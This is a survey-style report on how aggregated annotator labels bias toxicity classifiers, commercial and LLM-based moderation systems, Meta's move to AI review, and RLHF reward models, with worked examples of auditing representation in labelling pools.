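The survey found that Jigsaw's labels don't match its public definition of a toxic comment. Jigsaw defined one as rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and also likely to drive people out of a discussion, but its instructions let annotators mark a comment as toxic for either reason alone. Jigsaw did not document who the annotators were, where the texts came from or how the labelling worked. It also did not report how many members of any group labelled the data, or how often other annotators outvoted them.

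The scores are also easy to misread. Jigsaw scaled them against a dataset in which half the examples were toxic, so a score of 0.7 doesn't mean that 70% of readers would object. Perspective used only the first 501 characters of a text and no information about its author or the conversation around it.

### Whose posts Perspective misjudged

Jigsaw's own researchers reported in 2018 that Perspective scored harmless sentences such as "I am a gay man" as toxic. They built artificial test sentences to measure the problem, and Jigsaw later ran a public competition to reduce it, which few commercial providers have done. Jigsaw also retrained the model repeatedly but did not publish a list of changes, so outsiders cannot tell which fix led to which improvement.

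*Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* describes a 2021 audit in which Perspective scored the accounts of many prominent American drag queens as more toxic than those of white nationalists. Drag queens often trade insults as a friendly way of coping with hostility, but Perspective scored the words without information about who was speaking to whom. HateCheck, the set of hate speech test cases that Goyal and colleagues also used, includes harmless sentences containing reclaimed slurs, which are insults that the targeted community has adopted for itself. Four models, including Perspective, classified only about 18% to 40% of those sentences correctly. They classified harmless swearing almost perfectly, so offensive vocabulary in general was not the problem.

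Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues also conclude that Perspective flagged African American English disproportionately, as did the academic classifiers in the 2019 dialect experiment. According to *Toxic Bias* (2023), Perspective rated German text as more toxic than comparable text in other languages, which makes comparisons between countries unreliable. In one study that relied on Perspective's scores, deutschland.de ranked as the second most toxic web domain. Perspective made the opposite error in Hindi, scoring an abusive word 0.10 and the same insult in English 0.97, so a site with a threshold of 0.7 would have hidden the English insult and left the Hindi one up.

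Retraining Perspective changed its results without warning. When researchers rescored a well-known collection of prompts with a later version, about 10,000 prompts changed from toxic to non-toxic and 232 changed the other way. The number labelled toxic fell by 49%, and the order of 37 language models ranked by toxicity changed. Two audits from different years may therefore disagree only because Jigsaw changed the model between them.

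Some of Perspective's judgements will still affect language models after it is gone, because Google and DeepMind, among others, used it to remove toxic text from training data. This filtering also removed any harmless dialect posts that Perspective flagged. Researchers then often used Perspective to evaluate the resulting models, so those evaluations could not detect its mistakes.

### Reclaimed slurs and the people who reclaim them

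In *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (April 2026) tested whether a panel from the targeted community can settle which uses of a slur are harmless. They studied three communities and a slur that some members of each have reclaimed: the f-word for LGBTQIA+ people, the n-word for Black people and the b-word for women. They chose 100 posts for each slur, and 21 annotators labelled posts containing a slur reclaimed in their own community.

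The annotators marked whether the slur was reclaimed, whether it was derogatory and whom it targeted. They also said whether they would want a moderation system to report the post as hate speech, first if its author belonged to the community and then if the author didn't. The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which, like Fleiss' kappa, is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect. Scores of 0.8 or more count as high. They also calculated the average difference between Perspective's identity-attack score and the share of annotators who would want the post reported.

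| Slur | Agreement, author in the community | Agreement, author outside it | Perspective's distance, author in the community | Perspective's distance, author outside it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F-word | 0.17 | 0.24 | 0.31 | 0.30 |
| B-word | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.22 |
| N-word | 0.17 | −0.06 | 0.42 | 0.14 |

Members of each community disagreed widely about what to report. They agreed somewhat more on whether a slur was derogatory, with agreement scores from 0.19 to 0.33, but hardly at all on what kind of reclamation a post showed. In interviews, some traced their views to where and when they first heard the word. One trans interviewee didn't reclaim the f-word and thought it belonged to gay men who aren't trans. In a majority vote among LGBTQIA+ annotators, the others could therefore outvote trans people, just as a general panel can outvote LGBTQIA+ people.

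Nearly everyone may have wanted to report nearly every post by an outsider that used the n-word. Even a little disagreement lowers alpha sharply when one answer is rare, as it does kappa, so the score of −0.06 for the n-word may not mean that people disagreed often.

Perspective's scores for posts containing the n-word were much closer to annotators' judgements when the annotators imagined that an outsider had written the post. Every post with the word scored at least 0.40, including a joke about getting drunk with friends. The service therefore over-flagged Black people's own speech. It also gave a high score to a remark about smoking twenty cigarettes that used the British slang word for them.

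Perspective instead scored some posts about women too low. In one, an outsider called a woman with endometriosis an uptight "b\*tch" looking for fame. Most annotators would have reported it, but Perspective's score was 0.71 below the share who would have.

The distances are calculated as if Perspective's score were a probability, which it isn't, so the contrast between the two kinds of author is more reliable than any single distance. Chance and colleagues selected texts that Detoxify, an open toxicity classifier, had scored as either very toxic or not toxic. Detoxify was trained on data that Jigsaw had published for its competitions, so the sample may be unusually easy or hard for Perspective. The annotators came from networks for AI researchers, and Chance and colleagues don't claim that the annotators represent their communities.

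### Five commercial services

Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Moderation*, sent more than five million queries to Perspective and to moderation services from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. One of their test sets, ToxiGen, consists largely of machine-written statements that insult a group without using slurs, alongside harmless ones. Another, HateXplain, contains short posts that are often openly abusive.

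| Service | ToxiGen: harmless texts flagged | ToxiGen: hateful texts missed | HateXplain: harmless texts flagged | HateXplain: hateful texts missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 7.2% | 51.9% | 44.2% | 20.0% |
| Google | 39.1% | 35.5% | 76.8% | 4.0% |
| Microsoft | 16.4% | 63.9% | 61.2% | 10.3% |
| OpenAI | 5.6% | 33.2% | 41.1% | 8.9% |
| Perspective | 1.2% | 75.4% | 42.3% | 20.6% |

OpenAI's figure of 33.2% is probably a misprint. The paper gives OpenAI an accuracy of 70.3% on the ToxiGen texts, half of which were hateful, and that accuracy would require it to miss about 54% of the hateful ones.

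Perspective missed three quarters of the hateful ToxiGen statements. The remark "There goes the neighbourhood" is hostile in the same way and contains no slur or group name, so services like Perspective would probably miss it too.

The services over-flagged texts about Black, Jewish, Muslim and LGBTQIA+ people. Google's was the most extreme. It flagged 385 of 400 ToxiGen statements about Jewish people, although half of the 400 were harmless. To check whether the group names raised the scores, the researchers replaced minority terms with their majority counterparts and changed nothing else in the sentence. Terms for gay people raised scores by 0.24 on average, while terms for Latino people often lowered them slightly.

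The services were worst at detecting indirect abuse of LGBTQIA+ and disabled people, and Microsoft's also tended to miss abuse of Asian and Latino people. Both kinds of error affected LGBTQIA+ people, since the services could flag a harmless post for containing the word "gay" and miss an insult that avoided such words.

In the samples the researchers read, neutral sentences that merely named a group made up 6% of Perspective's false alarms and 15% to 27% of the other services'. These are shares of each service's own errors, not error rates. Jigsaw's work on the problem may explain Perspective's lower share.

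The audit also depends on other people's aggregated labels. In the same sample, the researchers judged that 2% to 13% of the texts labelled harmless were hateful, and that 7% to 12% of those labelled hateful were not. For the overall comparison on ToxiGen and Civil Comments, they kept only texts on which all annotators had agreed. This gives a cleaner test but removes every text on which one group outvoted another.

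### Moderation by language models

Platforms can give a large language model a written policy on hateful content to apply, instead of training a model on thousands of labelled comments. In November 2026, Chance and Chang tested this approach in *Policy Over Purpose*, using the 300 posts from the reclaimed-slur study. They compared four general models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o, with four systems built for moderation, and used Perspective as a baseline.

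No system's decisions reliably matched the annotators' judgments, and all systems did worst on language that Black communities have reclaimed. Systems built for moderation had no clear advantage. Chance and Chang then added explicit definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use to the prompt. This affected only the systems that take their policy from the prompt, and it changed their stated reasons more than their decisions.

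The result for Black communities is less certain than it looks. To score the systems, Chance and Chang reduced the annotators' answers to one label per post, but agreement on whether a use of the n-word was reclaimed had been −0.025, no better than chance. No system can consistently match labels that depend so heavily on who the annotators were, so some of the failure comes from the labels. Chance and Chang also counted any "unsafe" verdict from Meta's moderation system, LlamaGuard 3, as a judgement that the slur was derogatory, though the system may have flagged the post for another reason. The general models date from 2024, so newer ones may do better.

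Newer kinds of filter still have problems with dialect. *Not Safe for All* (2026) tests filters that screen requests to image generators, using prompts in standard, African American, Chicano, Singaporean and Indian English. One filter, PromptGuard, wrongly censored about 20% of harmless prompts in standard English, 44% in African American English and 50% in Chicano English. Another, LatentGuard, flagged a larger share of toxic prompts in African American English than in standard English, which is stricter treatment but not a false alarm. A third caught slightly fewer toxic prompts in dialect, so dialect speakers could be both more restricted and less protected. PromptGuard also wrongly censored 40% of harmless prompts in Indian English, so the paper's conclusion that this dialect has almost no gap can't hold for every filter.

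Differences between languages are larger. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* includes an audit of five open systems in eleven languages, ranging from a keyword list to two current language models built for moderation. The audit tested whether each system could rank harmful sentences above harmless ones that look similar, such as an attack that uses "queer" above a sentence about fighting for queer rights. In 51 of the 55 combinations of system and language, the system was less accurate than an individual native speaker.

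More capable systems did better in nine languages but stayed near chance in Arabic and in Hindi written in Latin letters. Better technology therefore widened the gap between the best-served and worst-served speakers. One system both over-flagged and under-protected the same language more than any other. The audit also shows why false positives alone are misleading. A system that understands nothing in a language may flag nothing, which makes its speakers look fairly treated while leaving them unprotected. (Two of the three researchers work at a company, Tuteliq, and the audit covered no commercial service.)

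Test sentences can't show what happens on a platform, where hate speech is rare and staff decide what to do with classifier scores. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues, 2026) uses a full day of public Twitter posts from September 2022, before the company was sold. Native speakers labelled 540,000 of them in eight languages. Five months later, 80% of the hateful posts were still online, and violent posts were no more likely to be gone than other hateful posts.

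The researchers also tested how well automatic systems could have found the posts. No classifier, at any threshold, caught most of the hate without also flagging many harmless posts. GPT-5.1, a newer language model from OpenAI, caught much of it but raised many false alarms. The classifiers were weakest in non-European languages. They were better at ranking posts. About half the hateful posts were in the top 3.2% of scores, so the scores could be used to choose which posts humans review.

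How much that helps depends on staffing. In a simulation using reported numbers of moderators, English, French and German speakers would have seen meaningfully less hate, while Arabic, Spanish and Portuguese would have remained effectively unmoderated. Speakers of Arabic, Spanish and Portuguese may go unprotected because a company employs too few moderators, even if its classifier's labels are sound.

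### Meta replaces reviewers

In March 2026, Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, announced that it would rely more on advanced AI and less on outside contractors to enforce its rules. In *Boosting Your Support and Safety on Meta's Apps With AI*, Meta (2026) says that the new systems work in languages spoken by 98% of people online, compared with around 80 languages before, and can adapt to slang and subcultures. Meta also reports that in early tests they caught twice as much adult sexual solicitation as review teams, with over 60% fewer mistakes. Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) names Accenture among the firms that had supplied reviewers.

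The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*, summarising a *Financial Times* report, says that language models have replaced about half of all human review requests at Meta, and that the company wants to pass 90% for some kinds of content by the end of the year. The models learned from human reviewers' past decisions, so if those reviewers consistently misread a dialect, the models may have learned to do the same.

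Meta employees told the *Guardian* in November that the company's AI moderation systems miss nuance, particularly outside English, and take down posts that should stay up, and that users find it harder to get mistakes corrected (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*). Heer (2026), in *Meta Insiders Concerned Over A.I. Content Moderation Push*, quotes the *Guardian* on "skeleton teams", some of which had lost half or two thirds of their staff. Meta replied that in its latest tests the systems make 13% fewer mistakes than human reviewers and find 10% more violations, and that users can appeal.

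The employees gave no error rates, and Meta's figures are averages, so both sides could be right. Suppose human reviewers get 10% of decisions wrong in every language. If the AI gets 8.5% wrong in languages that make up 95% of decisions and 12.5% wrong in the rest, its overall error rate is 8.7%, 13% lower than the humans'. But speakers of the less common languages would face 25% more mistakes than before. In its statement, Meta didn't break its figures down by language, dialect or targeted group, or say who decided what counted as a mistake.

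The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, has urged Meta to publish test results showing how the models perform across cultures and conflict zones. In *Meta's Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*, the Board's response to the March plan, Aswad, Carozza and colleagues also welcomed the prospect of fewer wrongful removals and better moderation in languages with little training data.

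On 1 October the Oversight Board opened an inquiry into moderation by language models, aiming to write guidance for the whole industry. Its *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026) asks for public comments on how the models compare with older systems and human reviewers, when cases should go to a person, how to prevent bias and how to audit the systems. The Board will also draw on early access to Meta's new system, but that access is confidential, so outsiders may be unable to check the Board's findings.

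### From a disparity to its cause

An auditor who finds that a system flags harmless posts in African American English knows only the texts and the scores. Several causes could have produced those scores, and each would require a different remedy.

| Possible cause | Record that would reveal it |
|---|---|
| Other annotators outvoted those who understood the dialect | Every annotator's answers and social group |
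| The form misled annotators | The instructions and the context they saw |
| The company collected mostly abusive posts in the dialect | The training texts and the search method |
| The model exaggerated a weak pattern in its labels | The labels beside the model's predictions for the same posts |
| The operator chose too low a threshold | The threshold and the actions that followed |

Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues call Perspective's disparities "measurable but not explicable" because Jigsaw kept most of these records to itself. An outside auditor can still rule out some explanations. *Not Safe for All* gave the image filters prompts with a comparable number of typing errors, to test whether they were only reacting to unfamiliar spelling, and found that dialect had a separate effect. Swapping "gay" for its majority counterpart shows that the word itself raises the score, but the model could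 have learned this from biased votes or from a lopsided collection of posts. In HateXplain, for example, 85% of the sentences that contained neutral words for minorities were labeled hate speech, so even fair labels could lead a classifier to associate those words with hate speech.

Tracing a disparity to aggregated labels would take an experiment on the company's own data:

1. Find the training posts that most resemble the wrongly flagged ones, and compare how annotators from different groups labelled them.
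2. Combine the same votes by another rule, for example one that counts each group equally, and see which labels change.
3. Retrain the same model on the new labels several times, keeping the texts and settings fixed, and repeat the audit.

If the disparity shrinks by more than the variation between runs, the original way of combining votes caused at least the part that disappeared. If it stays, the cause may be the selection of texts or an error that annotators from all groups made. The experiment also fails if no annotator in the pool understood the dialect, because there would be no dissenting votes to count. The company would then have to collect new judgements.

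Language models are harder to audit because they learn in several stages, from raw text, from people's ratings of their answers and sometimes from past moderation decisions. An auditor can download a fixed version of an open model and change its written policy, but the individual votes behind its training usually remain private. At Meta, an auditor would need records of who made each past decision and whether colleagues disagreed. If only one reviewer judged each post, there are no votes to recount, and several people would have to judge a sample again.

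Published profiles can identify annotators, so companies might instead let independent auditors run the experiment on company premises and publish only the results. The Oversight Board's confidential access resembles this, although its announcement mentions only the working system, not the decisions used to train it.

Researchers may soon lose the chance to audit Perspective. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues have saved its scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets and asked Jigsaw to release the model versions and annotation guidelines. Researchers can use the saved scores to look for further disparities among those texts, but after 31 December they won't be able to test how changing one word in a new sentence affects its score. Unless Jigsaw also releases the annotators' separate answers, nobody outside the company can recount their votes.

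## Preference data, model-written labels and images

Chatbot developers also train on many people's judgements. They show annotators two answers to the same question, ask which is better, and use the choices to train a reward model, a program that gives any answer a score. Then they adjust the chatbot to produce answers that score highly, a procedure known as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Often only one person judges each pair, so there is no vote. Instead, the reward model combines the annotators' judgements by fitting one set of scores to all their choices.

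### One score for two groups

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, imagine a chatbot that helps American high school students apply to college. Most of its users are well-off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which is government aid for low-income students. Suppose 80% of users are well-off, 20% are not, and everyone always picks the answer that suits them. The reward model gives each answer a score r, and a standard formula, the Bradley–Terry model, turns two scores into a probability:

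P(A chosen over B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B)).

To match the 80% share, training gives the answer that omits the grant a score ln 4 ≈ 1.39 points higher than the answer that mentions it. The scores would be the same if all users were alike and each chose the answer without the grant four times out of five. The chatbot then learns to leave out the grant, even when a low-income student asks.

The choices also don't record how much each person cares. If mentioning the grant makes a well-off student 1 unit worse off and a low-income student 10 units better off, the average gain is 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover such averages from choices alone, however many there are. They add that catering to whoever has the most extreme preferences could also be dangerous.

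With more than two answers, the scores follow the Borda count, an old voting rule that ranks options by how often they beat the others. When training has finished, every answer A satisfies

sum over B of P(A chosen over B) = sum over B of the share of people who chose A over B.

If the left side were smaller than the right for some answer, raising that answer's score would improve the fit, so training would continue. An answer with a higher score has a larger sum on the left, so it must have won a larger share of its comparisons.

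The Borda count can differ from a majority vote. Suppose 60% of the students using the chatbot are well-off and the rest are low-income, and the chatbot has three possible answers: essay advice, essay advice with a line about the grant, and a muddled version of the second. Well-off students rank them in that order. Low-income students rank the answer with the grant line first, the muddled version second and plain essay advice last.

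| Answer | Chosen over essay advice | Chosen over advice with grant | Chosen over muddled version | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Essay advice | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Advice with grant | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| Muddled version | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

The advice with the grant gets the highest score, although most users prefer plain essay advice to it. If 80% of users were well-off, essay advice would win by 80% to 60%. With four muddled versions instead of one, the advice with the grant would average 84% and win even with that share of well-off users. Whether the top-scoring answer matches a small group's preference can therefore depend on which other answers the developer included in the comparisons.

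*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists among the known faults of the Borda count that it can pass over an option that beats every other one head to head. According to *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026), reward models match the Borda count exactly only if the developer knows people's preferences for every pair of answers and the model is free to score each answer independently. Real reward models are trained on a small sample of pairs and generalise from it.

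Siththaranjan and colleagues suggest giving each answer a range of scores instead of a single score. They tested this on data from Anthropic in which some annotators had picked the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one. An ordinary reward model trained on both sets scored the harmful answer higher for 25.1% of prompts designed to trick a chatbot. Ranking answers by the low end of their range cut this to 13.4%, while accuracy on helpfulness fell only from 68.2% to 66.2%. The disagreement in this test came from two sets of instructions, not two social groups. A wide range also shows only that people disagreed, not who they were.

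### Whom reward models favour

Reward models predict rare preferences less accurately than common ones. In *PAFO*, Zhao, Ni and colleagues (2026) divided users by how common their preferences were and measured how often a reward model scored the answer each user had chosen above the one they had rejected. On one dataset, a model trained with the standard formula was right 87.9% of the time for majority preferences and 56.7% for minority ones. On another, the figures were 78.8% and 31.5%, so the model usually favoured the answer that minority users had rejected.

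PAFO trains a separate model for each group and then teaches a single model to imitate all of them. It raised minority accuracy to 75.0% and 74.5% on two datasets, with no real loss for the majority. Giving the groups different weights in training achieved most of the minority gain (73.3% and 72.7%), but lowered majority accuracy by about two points on the second dataset. The minority here means people with uncommon preferences, who needn't share a race, sex or religion.

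PRISM is a public dataset in which people from 75 countries compared chatbot answers and described their own backgrounds. *PEBS* (2026) used it for a broader test of how much one score can capture. It trained a reward model on the pooled choices of 1,113 participants, and the model predicted 64% of the choices made by 278 others, compared with 50% for guessing. A much smaller model did only about three points worse, so model size isn't the main obstacle. The remaining errors could come from real differences between people or from careless choices.

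*Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) compares the scores of seven reward models with the opinions of 60 demographic groups. The models scored the possible answers to 493 American survey questions, and Elle converted these scores to percentages and compared them with each group's answers. The scores were closest to the answers of people from the American South and people with less formal education, and furthest from those of some religious groups and people with more extreme politics. The ranking of groups was similar across models, with an average correlation of 0.67, but the correlation was only 0.3 for ethnic groups.

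The method itself may produce part of this pattern. A reward model that scored all the options almost equally would appear closest to the groups whose answers are most evenly split, and the answers of people with strong political views are rarely evenly split.

A reward model's leanings can come from the language model it was built from, as well as from its annotators. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) compared ten reward models built from either Google's Gemma or Meta's Llama. When the prompt asked for the greatest thing ever in one word, a Gemma-based model gave its highest scores to versions of "Love", while a Llama-based model from the same developer, trained on the same human choices, gave its highest scores to versions of "Freedom". The difference between the two families also appeared when Christian and colleagues trained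 their own reward models on identical data. An auditor who finds a leaning in a reward model therefore can't assume that its annotators shared it.

Averages can also hide biases. Ghazaryan and Dönmez (2026), in *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased*, tested 27 reward models and examined five closely. The leading models tended to prefer sentences that contradicted stereotypes about race and religion, but to prefer ones that repeated stereotypes about gender and occupation. These tendencies cancelled out in a combined score, so the models looked neutral.

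Some tests change only the user's stated identity. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) found that a reward model gave an identical answer a higher score when the prompt described a white or male person. Most of this bonus has little effect, because training compares a chatbot's answers with its other answers to the same prompt, which all get the bonus. The bonus matters where it differs between answers. Answers written for the white version of a prompt scored 0.331 points higher under that version than under the Black version, while answers written for the Black version scored 0.153 points higher under the white version. Half the difference, about 0.09, is a reward for giving Black and white users different answers. For gender, this reward is about 0.15. The same caution applies to *Towards Large Language Models that Benefit for All* (2025), which reports significant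 gaps between demographic groups' average scores in all eight reward models it tested.

### African American English in reward models

Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025), in *Rejected Dialects*, tested 17 reward models on African American Language, which most of the moderation studies call African American English. They took 1,843 questions from a standard benchmark, each with a preferred and a rejected answer, and used grammar and spelling rules to translate the questions and answers into the dialect. They then measured how often each model still gave the preferred answer the higher score.

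Every model did worse in the dialect, by 4 percentage points on average, and the drop was significant for 12 of the 17. One model correctly favoured a refusal when a user asked for a partner's iPhone PIN in mainstream English, but favoured the answer that gave out a PIN when the question was asked in dialect. All 17 models also scored answers in mainstream English higher, even when the question was in dialect. This preference may not be a fault, since Mire and colleagues cite research in which speakers of the dialect preferred a chatbot that used standard English to one that used the dialect.

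The rule-based translations may exaggerate the problem. Dialect speakers who checked the spelling rules rated the translations 4.69 out of 5 for keeping the meaning but 3.01 for sounding natural, so reward models could be giving them lower scores for sounding unnatural rather than for being in dialect. Mire and colleagues also scored 2,365 pairs of texts that people had written or translated themselves. Six models scored the mainstream version higher, nine scored the dialect version higher and two showed no significant difference. These texts were mostly social media posts without a question, which are unlike the text reward models are trained on.

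In August 2026, *The Dialect Tax* (Elle, 2026) gave ten reward models each problem in both dialects, with the same correct answer. Eight models scored the two versions differently. Scores were higher for standard English on algorithm problems and for the dialect on logic and planning, but all the differences were small. Because the answer never changed, the difference is again a bonus attached to the question. This weakens the claim that reward models generally score the dialect lower, but it doesn't contradict the 4-point drop in accuracy, which measures whether the better answer scores higher.

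Mire and colleagues suggest that the drop arises partly because preference datasets contain little African American English. If so, part of the problem is a shortage of texts, like the shortage of women in the smile detector's training data, and more data could help. The researchers had no records of who made the choices, so their study can't show whether other annotators outvoted Black ones.

### Changing who chooses

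Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) varied the raters in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*. They asked 1,095 Americans and Germans to rate chatbot answers about gender on five-point scales, with about three raters for each of 1,761 answers. They then tuned seven language models on the ratings, using a method that learns directly from preferences without a reward model. Another language model, GPT-4o-mini, scored the results.

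Models tuned on women's ratings produced less toxic answers than models tuned on men's, by 0.035 points. The way of handling disagreement made a bigger difference:

| Ratings used in training | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|
| All ratings, kept separate | −0.242 |
| Average rating of each answer | −0.229 |
| Majority vote | −0.158 |
| One rater's rating | −0.146 |
| Only answers on which all raters agreed | −0.039 |

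The gap between keeping all ratings and taking a majority vote is 0.084, more than twice the gap between women's and men's ratings. Part of it could come from the amount of data, since keeping every rating gives more training examples, and raters agreed on only about 260 answers. But averaging also leaves one label per answer and did almost as well as keeping every rating, so majority voting, which ignores how far apart the raters were on the five-point scale, seems to discard useful information.

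These results show which models GPT-4o-mini rated as less toxic, not that the outvoted raters would have liked those models better. For the same reason, the finding that models tuned on Black raters' judgements scored 0.046 lower for emotional awareness than models tuned on white raters' is hard to interpret. Black raters had found the original answers more emotionally aware than white raters did, so their ratings created less pressure to change the models, and GPT-4o-mini evidently applied a different standard.

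In *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, Sana, Wu and Wells (2026) used a selection method from citizens' assemblies to make preference data more representative. They drew a panel of 145 PRISM participants by lottery, with quotas that matched the American population on seven traits, and trained models only on the panel's choices. They then judged the models against 75 principles drawn up by a representative group of Americans. The panel-trained models ranked first under all six ways of combining the results, ahead of models trained on the full pool. Models trained on everyone's choices, weighted by each person's chance of selection, also beat those trained on the unweighted pool. This weighting works much like the reweighting by group that Ueda and colleagues tested.

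The quotas cover one trait at a time, so a panel can have the right share of women and of Black people but too few Black women. Some participants from other countries also filled places in the American quotas.

Keeping more people's choices also keeps more careless ones. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) removed the most inconsistent annotators from their data, which reversed the majority's judgment of harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. They argue that developers should check whether answers express real preferences before deciding how to combine them. Anyone using such a filter would also need to check whether it removes more people from some groups than from others.

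Preference data can also leave out an annotator's outlook when neither of the model answers they choose between expresses it. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) compared 21 language models with 15,000 people in five countries and found that the models' preferences varied much less than the people's.

None of these experiments used the data behind a leading commercial chatbot. Google's reports on its Gemini models mention diversity of gender, age and race in some data collection, but *Decoding Alignment* found it unclear whether this covered the people who compared answers.

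### Labels written by language models

Developers and researchers increasingly use language models instead of paid people to label data. In *Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics* (2025), three language models labelled texts from four tasks that human annotators had already completed. How often a model agreed with an annotator depended mostly on how much the annotators had disagreed with one another, and much less on the annotator's demographic group. The paper concludes that researchers can use such labels without substantially harming any group's representation.

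*Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (September 2026) found a similar pattern in data from 14 studies. It set aside each of three human coders in turn and compared the language models with that person. Agreement fell sharply on texts that people disagreed about, and the models also disagreed more with one another on them.

An overall agreement rate can still hide a model's disagreement with a small group. If 80% of the group and 30% of everyone else find a comment harmful, a model that labels it harmless agrees with 20% of the group and 70% of the others. If such comments make up 2% of a dataset, they lower the group's total agreement with the model by only one percentage point relative to everyone else's, even though the model disagrees with most of the group on every one of them.

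Language models also seem to disagree less than people do. Oesterling and colleagues found that any two of the models they used as annotators gave conflicting labels on 10% to 20% of items in a safety dataset, and cite earlier research in which human annotators conflicted more. *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty* (2026) states its main finding in its title. *Beyond Hard Labels* (November 2026) sums up recent studies as finding that the spread of models' labels only partly matches human disagreement, and that how closely it matches varies by model.

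A model that predicts the right amount of disagreement may still mistake the minority view for the majority view. *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (2025) measures disagreement as p(1 − p), where p is the share of people who would say "yes". This equals 0.16 whether p is 0.2 or 0.8, so a model that predicted 0.8 when the true share was 0.2 could score perfectly on this measure.

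Using one model's answer as the label removes a dissenting group earlier than a vote does, because there are no individual votes to recount later. When most people find a comment harmless, some small panels will still label it harmful, but a model that always gives the most common opinion never would. Asking the model for a probability would avoid this if the probability were accurate, but the studies of disagreement give reason to doubt that it would be.

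Amin, Tian and colleagues (2026) make a good case for model-written labels in *From Fallback to Frontline*. They find that, under common conditions, language models can estimate a group's average judgement better than human annotators can, including members of the group. The reason is partly statistical. If 80% of a group finds a comment harmful, one member's yes-or-no answer has a root-mean-square error of 40 points as an estimate of that figure, and the average of three members' answers has an error of 23. A model that is consistently 15 points too low would have a slightly smaller error than the average of seven members' answers.

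But in training, members' random errors mostly cancel out over thousands of similar comments, while the model's 15-point error remains and a classifier learns it. So although the model may be the better guide to a single comment, a few members' answers on each comment could be better for a training set, provided the sample of members isn't itself skewed. Amin and colleagues also identify limits beyond which human judgement remains essential.

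A classifier trained and tested on one model's labels will look accurate even where it repeats that model's errors, much like one trained and tested on labels from the same skewed pool of annotators. A sample of human judgements would reveal these errors, but only if the developer keeps a record of each annotator's group and individual answers.

### Images and medical readings

Image generators have reward models too, which learn from people's choices between pictures. In *Bias at the End of the Score* (2026), the scores of such models depended significantly on the race and gender of the person shown. Part of this effect may have other causes, because images meant to differ only in race or gender often also differed in earrings, facial hair or background. Steering an image generator by the scores changed the mix of people in its pictures.

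*From Preferences to Prejudice* (2025) found gender and ethnic biases in datasets of people's choices between images, then tested whether they passed to reward models. It compared three reward models with CLIP, the general image model all three started from. This separates the bias added by training on the choices from the bias already in CLIP, which comparisons of finished chatbots seldom do. The comparison can't show whether a different group of people would have chosen differently.

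Labelling the emotion in a face is also difficult because annotators are guessing what someone else feels. Prabhakaran and colleagues re-analysed emotion labels for written comments, so those labels don't show whether an annotator's sex, race or culture affects the emotion that person sees in a face. Testing that would require annotators from several groups to label the same photographs, ideally with the photographed person's own account for comparison. If most of a panel sees anger where the person felt none, a larger panel from the same population will probably see anger too.

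When a panel of clinicians sets a medical label, combining their readings can correct individual slips, but it can't add anything that none of them looked for. Suppose three radiologists agree that an X-ray shows mild arthritis in a knee, but the patient reports severe pain. A program trained on the consensus learns "mild". If the usual grading scale overlooks a cause of pain that is more common in one group of patients, the program will underestimate that group's pain, and the radiologists' agreement will only make the label look more certain.

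This problem is closer to the American health system's use of past spending to measure need than to a vote lost in aggregation, because the clinicians may have graded the X-ray correctly. The patient's report isn't necessarily the better label, since pain has causes outside the knee. A direct test would train the same program on the same X-rays twice, once with the radiologists' grades and once with patients' reports, and compare how well each version predicts pain in each group. The figures on 13 radiologists that Cabitza and colleagues cite can't replace that test, because they measure only how much clinicians agree with one another.

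## How to measure the imbalance in a dataset and a classifier

Most of the studies so far could use only the annotator votes and profiles that the dataset builders had kept. An auditor who can see a company's records and collect new judgements can directly measure whether the aggregated labels under-represent a group, and whether the classifier does too.

The figures in the worked examples are invented. A news site has a dataset of 10,000 comments, each labelled by five annotators, and a classifier trained on the majority labels. The site serves a region where 10% of residents are Roma, and 2,000 of the comments are about Roma people.

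### Who is in the pool and who judged what

The first check compares a group's share of the annotators with its share of the people the classifier affects:

representation ratio = (group's share of the pool) / (group's share of the affected people).

The affected people include those whose posts the classifier will judge and those the posts are about, who may never visit the site. If 16 of the 400 annotators (4%) are Roma and Roma make up 10% of the affected people, the ratio is 4% / 10% = 0.4, where 1 would be proportional. Because a few prolific annotators can supply most of the labels, the auditor should repeat the calculation with labels instead of people. If Roma annotators supplied 1,000 of the 50,000 labels (2%), the ratio falls to 0.2.

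The second check is coverage, the share of comments about a group that at least one member of the group judged. Suppose Roma annotators judged 190 of the 2,000 comments about Roma people, or 9.5%. If a group supplies a share q of all labels and the company assigns comments at random to panels of n, the expected coverage is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ = 1 − 0.98⁵ ≈ 9.6%.

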